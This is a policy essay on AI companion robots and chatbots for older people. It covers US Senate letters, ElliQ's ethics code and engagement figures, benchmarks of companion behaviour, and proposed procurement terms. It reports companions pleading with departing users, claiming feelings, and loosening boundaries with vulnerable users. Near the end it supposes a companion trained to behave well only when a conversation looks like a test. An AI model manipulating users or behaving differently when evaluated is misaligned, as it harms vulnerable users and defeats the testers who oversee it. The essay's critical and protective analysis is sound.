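On 29 July 2026 Senators Gillibrand and Kelly wrote to nine companies about older and disabled users of AI companions. *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, from Kelly's office, lists them as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity AI, X, Meta, Luka (which makes Replika) and Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI). The senators did not write to Intuition Robotics, the AI companion company that sells most directly to older people and public agencies.

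In the letters, published by Gillibrand's office (2026), the senators asked how many users fall into each of seven age bands, the highest being 85 and over. They also asked how the companies allow for cognitive impairment, what makes a product limit or end a conversation, whether it can alert relatives, and whether older people help to design it. Honest answers would show whether the companies know enough about their older users to notice harm. The senators wanted replies by 31 August, but the letters did not legally compel anyone to answer, and no replies appear to be public.

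The hearing that Kelly had requested took place on the same day, but its subject had changed. The committee called it "The AI Deception Machine: Deepfakes, Chatbots, and the New Frontier of Senior Fraud". According to LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofits that serve older people, two victims of AI fraud testified, along with experts in banking, consumer protection, privacy and cybersecurity. The recommendations covered topics such as fake videos, bank transfers and a central place to report scams. But one of the experts, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, told Kelly that parts of the Senior Chatbot Protection Act were "extraordinarily useful".

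Americans over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, so fraud deserves attention, but using AI to steal from older people is already illegal. A different problem arises when a company legally sells an older person an AI companion and trains it to keep them talking.

The committee's staff published a report that day, *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), which discusses only the benefits of companions. It uncritically repeats New York's claim that ElliQ cut loneliness by 95%, and treats frequent use as a sign of success. The staff recommended the bill to study AI's effects but did not mention the Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which Kelly had introduced six days earlier. The committee did not formally adopt the report.

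### Forgotten notices and wellness claims

A notice at the first interaction satisfies the basic EU rule but doesn't help a user who later forgets it. New York also requires a reminder every three hours during continuous conversation, which helps a person who talks all evening more than someone who uses a companion in short bursts. Intuition Robotics advertises more than 45 interactions a day with ElliQ. If each lasted two minutes, they would total about an hour and a half, and New York would require only the notice at the start of the day.

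The Senior Chatbot Protection Act would require a notice at the start of each conversation, which in this example could mean 45 a day. That might help her remember, but it could also irritate or distress her. Legislators therefore cannot fix the problem just by requiring more frequent notices. A rule against chatbots pleading with users who try to leave protects someone even if she has forgotten every notice.

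Medical regulation offers little further protection. In the EU and the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. A business that promises to treat depression may have to provide evidence that its product is safe and works, but it can usually sell the same software as an ordinary consumer product if it instead promises companionship and less loneliness. The US Food and Drug Administration typically does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products that only promote general wellness.

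Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois and Nevada also regulate AI in mental health services. But a companion presented as a friend can avoid rules written for therapists, even though a user may tell it about her grief every night. NewDays's advertising for Sunny came closer to making a medical claim.

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that nobody should need a clinical trial to sell a purring toy cat, and that the cost of medical approval could leave the market to a few large companies. The argument is weaker when a company cites health benefits to win public money, as Intuition Robotics did in Washington State. An agency that buys a product for its effect on health can ask for evidence of that effect, whether or not the product is legally a medical device.

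### Should the law protect people because they are old?

Lawmakers could close the gap between minors and adults by giving people over 65 some of the protections that minors have. Supporters can point out that dementia, widowhood and living alone all become more common with age. In their letter to the FTC, Scott and Gillibrand argued that changes in the ageing brain could make older adults more susceptible to confusion and deception. The Alliance for Retired Americans (2026) praised the Senior Chatbot Protection Act for recognising the "unique risks" that chatbots can pose to older people, so some of the people such a law would single out want it.

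Critics of age-based protection object that it stigmatises competent adults. The law restricts what companies may offer children because it presumes that children cannot yet make certain decisions for themselves. It presumes that adults can, until someone shows otherwise, and special rules for people aged 65 and over would weaken that presumption for tens of millions who have given no reason to doubt their judgement. Scott and Gillibrand seem to have taken this objection seriously, since they also wrote that they "respect the autonomy and decision-making power of older adults".

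Age is also a poor guide to who needs help. A rule for people over 65 would cover one of the two ElliQ users compared earlier, the self-reliant Anthony Niemiec, but not the other, Dena Divelbiss, who has early-onset Alzheimer's disease at 63. Companies would also have to find out their users' ages to enforce the rule, so everyone might have to prove their age before talking to a chatbot.

The objection is strongest against rules that limit what older people themselves may do. In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft would have required providers to help older users name an emergency contact and barred services from imitating an older user's relatives. The ban would have protected a widow with dementia from a cloned voice that she takes for her husband's. But it would also have stopped a lucid 70-year-old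 widow from knowingly talking to an imitation of her late husband, while her 40-year-old daughter could still do so.

The Senior Chatbot Protection Act largely avoids the problem, despite its name. Its design rules would protect users of every age and restrict the company rather than the user. A competent 75-year-old would lose nothing if, for example, a company could no longer try to make her feel guilty for going to bed. Companies would have to report serious incidents by age group, but only if they already knew the user's age or the user had volunteered it.

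The bill treats memory impairment and "limitations related to social isolation" as examples of age-related limitations. This wording is unfair to older people, who report less loneliness than middle-aged people in AARP's surveys. It could also help a company argue that the clause does not cover Divelbiss, because early-onset dementia is by definition not a disease of old age. Deleting the words "age-related" would fix both problems and protect more people. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from an American privacy group, covers users in general and would let people sue companies that break its disclosure and privacy rules.

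A user who cannot remember that her companion is a machine needs more protection than a general rule gives, and a law can provide it by referring to her impairment instead of her age. The EU's ban already does this by listing disability separately from age. The extra duties could begin when the company or agency has good reason to know of the impairment, such as when a case manager orders a robot for a client diagnosed with dementia.

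Age remains useful for counting harm. If companies reported incidents separately for users over 75, regulators could find out whether these users are harmed more than others, and the reporting would not restrict older people's choices.

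## Can a companion be built that neither manipulates nor deceives?

Intuition Robotics has promised, in a code of ethics for its robot ElliQ, to give up several tactics that the law still allows. The company's founder first drafted the code in 2016, before the robot existed. In an August 2026 preprint led by a scholar at the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, Berlinger and colleagues examined the code rule by rule. Two of the seven authors work for Intuition Robotics. The paper analyses the company's documents, not the robot's behaviour, so it is good evidence of what the company wants ElliQ to be like but can't show whether ElliQ follows the rules.

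### The rules for ElliQ

Under the code in Intuition Robotics' *Building responsible AI*, ElliQ must never pose as a human. The robot has no eyes or mouth, and the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, said the "Q" in its name reminds users that it is a machine (Spencer, 2023, *Chatty new AI-based companion robots are being used to helps seniors*). Berlinger and colleagues write that ElliQ tells users it is a robot if it detects that they are confused. This would remind users who forget, which a notice on the first day does not do. But their preprint includes no test of how well the software recognises confusion, and some users told Spencer that they sometimes need to remember that ElliQ isn't alive.

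The company also promises that ElliQ's suggestions will serve the user's wellbeing, and that they will follow the user's wishes "when possible". ElliQ negotiates wellness goals with the user, and if a relative proposes one, the user has to agree before ElliQ promotes it. Health professionals can set others, such as medication instructions, if the user connects them to ElliQ. But under the "when possible" wording, the company can decide when not to follow a user's wishes, which matters most for someone whose memory is failing.

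A third promise is never to exploit the relationship to sell more products or services. A companion that kept it would not recommend an armchair because a shop had paid for the advice. Yet Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) allow the company to resell other firms' services through the robot, such as transport and fitness, and to charge a fee for their use. Some of these offers may be kind, such as a taxi for a woman who can no longer drive. Outsiders could judge them better if the company published what it earns from each.

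ElliQ is also supposed to encourage contact with other people and to limit how often it approaches its user each day. The published code doesn't give the limit.

Intuition Robotics says users should have "complete control" over their personal data and that it will make sure they truly understand what they consent to. Skuler's team discussed whether a relative who pays for the robot should have a claim on what it records, and decided that the user must consent. The company's *ElliQ Privacy Policy* requires much less, treating anyone who uses the service as having read and agreed to it. Under that policy, Ruth, the hypothetical widow, could give her agreement just by replying when the robot says good morning. *Navigating Privacy and Trust*, a research review by LaRubbio, Grba and Freed (2025), reports that older people often struggle to find and understand such policies.

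Nobody outside the company enforces any of this. Skuler preferred a code to an internal "ethics police" that would have to approve every feature, and the detailed guidance on what ElliQ must never say or do is unpublished. Under the 2023 terms, the entire agreement consists of those terms and the company's other legal notices, so a user probably could not sue over a broken promise in the code. The code covers the robot but not its advertising. ElliQ's brochure for prospective users quotes a participant who says, "She cares about me", a claim that the honesty rule would presumably stop the robot from making.

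### Sixty interactions a day

The company's publicity fits badly with the rule that limits how often ElliQ approaches people. Fortune reported that in 2023 New York's Office for the Aging listed 33.6 interactions a day among the robot's achievements. Skuler told Spencer that the average user still interacted with it more than 30 times a day after six months. The first evidence of the robot's "impact" in Intuition Robotics' press release *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) is that pilot users engaged with it 60 times a day. On a page for healthcare organisations, the company credits the robot's results to "deep trust and daily engagement".

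Berlinger and colleagues conclude from the code that marketing is "ethically unsound" if it puts interaction with an AI above interaction with people. The company, Intuition Robotics, could answer that reporting a high number of interactions doesn't do this, and that a health product only helps people who use it. Its brochure for case managers also reports that 85% of users feel more connected to the outside world. But this figure measures a feeling, and the brochure doesn't give a number of visits or calls to compare with its 45 interactions a day.

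Skuler said in 2025 that ElliQ starts about 60% of interactions. If that share held in the Washington pilot, ElliQ started about 36 exchanges a day, or one every 27 minutes for someone awake for 16 hours. Either the company's daily limit on approaches is high, or the company doesn't count all of these exchanges as approaches. Users told Spencer their one complaint was that ElliQ could be too chatty, though they can turn this down in the settings.

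The company has also said that 75% of interactions in New York related to users' well-being. LeadingAge reports that 50% of use was for companionship and 24% for health and wellness. Together these make 74%, so the company may have counted companionship itself as well-being. If so, the 75% figure isn't evidence that the companionship did anyone good.

### How to tell welcome company from induced use

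Ruth might talk to her robot 60 times a day because she enjoys it, or because it speaks to her every half hour and she was brought up to answer. An evaluator could separate the two by making the robot speak less. Suppose that the robot normally starts 36 exchanges a day and Ruth starts 24, and that for a fortnight the company halves the robot's share to 18:

| What Ruth does | Exchanges she starts | Daily total | Most likely explanation |
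|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the robot out more | 36 | 54 | She wanted company, and the robot usually spoke first |
| Carries on as before | 24 | 42 | The missing prompts had produced conversations she did not seek |
| Seeks it out less | 12 | 30 | The prompts had also been leading her to start conversations |

A cold or a visit from her sister could affect how often a user turns to the robot in any one fortnight, so the evaluator would need to choose at random which users get fewer prompts and compare many users. Medication reminders would have to continue. A forgetful user may also seek the robot out less because she has forgotten that it plays music, not because she enjoys the quiet, so someone other than the robot should ask her whether she missed it.

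The evaluator would need logs of who started each exchange, which prompts the user refused and how each conversation ended. Outsiders rarely get these logs. Broadbent, a researcher quoted in The Robot Report, said that the company behind ElliQ had primarily run a study of it itself, with 15 government organisations.

### Requirements that someone could test

The main charges against companions translate into requirements for their design:

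| Charge | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| It pressures people who want to leave | It answers a goodbye with one short farewell, then stays quiet until the next prompt the user has agreed to | Say goodbye hundreds of times and count replies that plead, tease or ask a question |
| It invents feelings to get its way | It never claims to need or miss its user, or to suffer | Tell it that you are going to ignore it, switch it off or send it back |
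| People forget what it is | It repeats in plain words that it is a machine, what it remembers and who can see that | Ask users a week later to explain this in their own words |
| It displaces other people | Its users see and ring others as often as similar people without one | Ask both groups about visits and calls |
| It leaves attached users stranded | The supplier gives notice, and a person helps the user through the ending | Check the contract and the money set aside for it |

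Users must also be able to stop the companion in their own words. LaRubbio and colleagues describe research in which older people disliked learning voice assistants by trial and error, because a wrongly worded request failed without explanation. A companion that recognises "stop" but not "that's enough, dear" keeps some people in a conversation they are trying to end, even if it never pleads with them to stay.

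Measuring how much human contact Ruth has intrudes on her privacy. A robot could count her visitors more accurately than she could remember them, but this would mean monitoring her front door. Older people in the studies that LaRubbio and colleagues review wanted assistants to share sensitive information only with those who need it. A short conversation with a person twice a year would reveal less about Ruth than continuous monitoring, and would also give her some human contact.

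A companion app can let users say goodbye without manipulating them. In the Harvard audit of farewells, the wellness app Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Its result fits the view that incentives shape how companions behave, but it is a single case, and a wellness app has less use for a jealous character than a role-play app does, whoever owns it.

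Finding no failures in 200 attempts also doesn't prove that a companion never fails. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester who finds no failures in *n* attempts can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, which here is 1.5%. At that rate, someone who said goodnight every night would hear about five manipulative replies a year.

Intuition Robotics charges individual buyers by subscription, and a change in its renewal policy shows how the resulting incentives can work. Under its 2023 terms, an expired annual subscription became a monthly one, expressly so that nobody would be committed to another year by accident. According to its sales page, an annual membership, which costs $588 in advance, now renews for another 12 months. Customers who have become forgetful are the most likely to pay for a year they don't want.

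### What benchmarks of companion behaviour measure

Benchmarks let outsiders test a language model without its maker's help. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) looked for replies that encourage people to treat a chatbot as a companion. They picked 53 detailed accounts of companionship from Reddit's ChatGPT forum and identified recurring behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, grieving or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 test messages based on 31 of these behaviours.

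Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered every message once. A fifth model, Qwen-3, rated the answers low, medium or high on eight traits. Four of the traits encourage companionship: flattering the user with agreement, making human-like claims, keeping the user talking and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries, for example by suggesting human company or admitting to being a program.

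All four models encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries, Gemma-3 by the widest margin and Phi-4 by the narrowest. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person or partner. But when users disclosed grief, loneliness or other troubles, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 maintained boundaries least. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, though this describes those two models better than o3-mini and Phi-4, which kept more distance from troubled users. Presenting the AI as better than people was the least common of the four companionship-encouraging traits across the models.

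These models are now old, and none was playing a companion character. The scoring also shows how hard it is to define what should count as a fault. INTIMA treats follow-up questions that go beyond what the user needs to know as a way to retain the user, so a companion would lose marks for asking Ruth how her hip was.

Tests on single messages miss behaviour that develops over a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced AnthroBench, which simulates whole conversations and uses language models to detect 14 human-like behaviours. The four general-purpose systems it tested showed similar behaviours, mainly relationship-building and speaking as "I". Some behaviours took several turns to appear, and once a reply contained one, the next reply was more likely to contain others. A buyer who tries a companion for two minutes may therefore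 miss some of its human-like behaviours.

Neither benchmark measures manipulation directly, because a model can say "I" and build a relationship without exploiting anyone. The newer EUDAIMONIA and CompanionSafe come closer because they examine guilt, cliffhangers and what happens when a user wants to leave. A buyer would still have to run such tests on the finished product, because its persona and memory can change how the underlying model behaves.

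### Warmth helps people and binds them

When 83-year-old Deanna Dezern told her ElliQ that a friend had died, it replied that it would hug her if it had arms. She burst into tears. "It was so what I needed," she told Spencer, adding that she tells the robot things she won't tell her daughters or grandchildren.

A colder machine would probably have helped her less. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, chatbots eased loneliness mainly by making people feel heard, and Skuler told AARP that machines must offer "real companionship" and not just utility. The bond is part of ElliQ's design, and when Intuition Robotics introduced the robot, the company said its designer, Yves Béhar, spoke of subtle expressions that would "develop a unique bond" between robot and owner.

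The same warmth may keep Dezern from confiding in her daughters. The psychologist Julianne Holt-Lunstad, who studies loneliness, told Spencer that AI may be "just dampening the signal" that sends lonely people to look for company. That worry seems to apply less to Marie Broadbent, a blind 92-year-old in hospice care who used ElliQ. She had visitors every day and played the organ at two churches, but she wanted a voice in the house after everyone had gone home.

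Designers can remove much of the danger by having a companion pay attention to the user without making demands on her. In the hug reply, the robot responds to Dezern's loss, admits that it has no arms and asks nothing of her, though it does imply a wish to comfort her that it presumably lacks. "I'll be lonely without you" gives her a false reason to stay, the machine's loneliness. A company could ban such appeals entirely and lose little of the comfort.

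But attention alone also creates attachment. Some people will grow fond of a companion that remembers the cat's name and asks about the funeral, even if every sentence is honest, and the better it listens, the more they will tell it. LaRubbio and colleagues point out that assistants generally become more useful as people disclose more, so the warmth also comes with a loss of privacy. No rule about wording can prevent this. A designer who accepts the attachment for the sake of the comfort takes on a duty to keep other people in the user's life and to plan for when the companion is no longer available.

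### What users are owed when a service ends

Banino (2026) notes in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* that people have been known to mourn their robot vacuum cleaners. A companion that has listened to someone every evening for three years will be missed more. Banse reported that Jan Worrell, the widow on the Washington coast, got her ElliQ through a pilot that promised it free for only one year. She still had it in 2026, but keeping it was not entirely her decision.

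Under the 2023 terms, Intuition Robotics may change, suspend or discontinue ElliQ "at any time without notice". The user never owns the robot, so she must return it after cancelling, and the company can charge her $1,500 if she returns it late. She is supposed to have its memory erased first, which protects her privacy but destroys any family stories she told it. The company says it will act in good faith to refund unused fees if a user is no longer physically or mentally able to use the service.

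The most likely reason for a user to lose her companion is that she moves. People in assisted living or adult family homes aren't eligible for Washington's programme, according to ElliQ, and the 2023 terms bar users from moving the robot without the company's written consent. Someone whose health fails may therefore lose her home and her companion at the same time, when she most needs something familiar.

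A decent ending would give her time and a person to talk to. The supplier should warn her months ahead, help her save the stories and photographs she wants, and delete the rest. It could also gradually reduce the robot's prompts while a volunteer starts phoning her. The robot should not plead with her or say that it is dying. If she has dementia, she may ask where the robot is long after it has gone, so whoever looks after her needs to know its name and what she used to do with it.

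### What designers, buyers and care homes control

No single party can meet all these requirements:

| | Controls | Cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The persona, the training rewards, the timing of prompts and what the software remembers | Whether an agency cuts visits after buying robots |
| Public buyer | Which results earn payment, who can inspect the logs, and whether to fund human callers too | What the companion says in any one conversation |
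| Care home | How staff introduce the companion, when it is switched on and whether someone sits with the resident | How the model behaves after an update |

The public buyer has the most leverage over a company. Berlinger and colleagues note that the agencies hosting ElliQ's pilots reviewed it first, whereas a companion sold directly to consumers is unlikely to face any such review. An agency that buys hundreds of robots can also refuse terms that one widow has to accept. It could start with these three, drafted here in plain language:

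1. Before each software update reaches users, a tester chosen by the agency will say goodbye to the companion 300 times, after conversations of different lengths. No reply may ask the user to stay, claim that the companion needs or misses the user, or hint at something more to keep the user talking.
2. Each month the supplier will report how many exchanges the companion started, how many users started and how many prompts they refused, counting everyone who received a companion. No payment or renewal will depend on a higher total, and the supplier will not train the companion to raise it. Twice a year, agency staff will ask users how often they see and speak to other people.
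3. The supplier will give 90 days' notice before ending the service and keep it running until then. It will give users a readable copy of anything they want to keep, and will charge no late-return fees. Before the first delivery, it will deposit enough money with the agency to pay for this.

The agency can test the first term mostly with simulated users, a role GPT-4o played in the Harvard audit. If all 300 replies pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. A company might train its companion to behave well only when a conversation looks like a test, so the agency should also read some real goodbyes from users who have agreed to share them.

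The ban on training is the hardest part to verify, because the reports cover only what the companion did. The agency would need the right to inspect what the supplier rewards in training. It can still watch for warning signs, such as the companion starting more exchanges after an update while users refuse more of them.

The deposit matters because a supplier is most likely to close a service when it has run out of money, and by then it is unlikely to be able to keep a promise of 90 days' notice. An agency can confirm that the deposit is in place before anyone grows attached to a robot.
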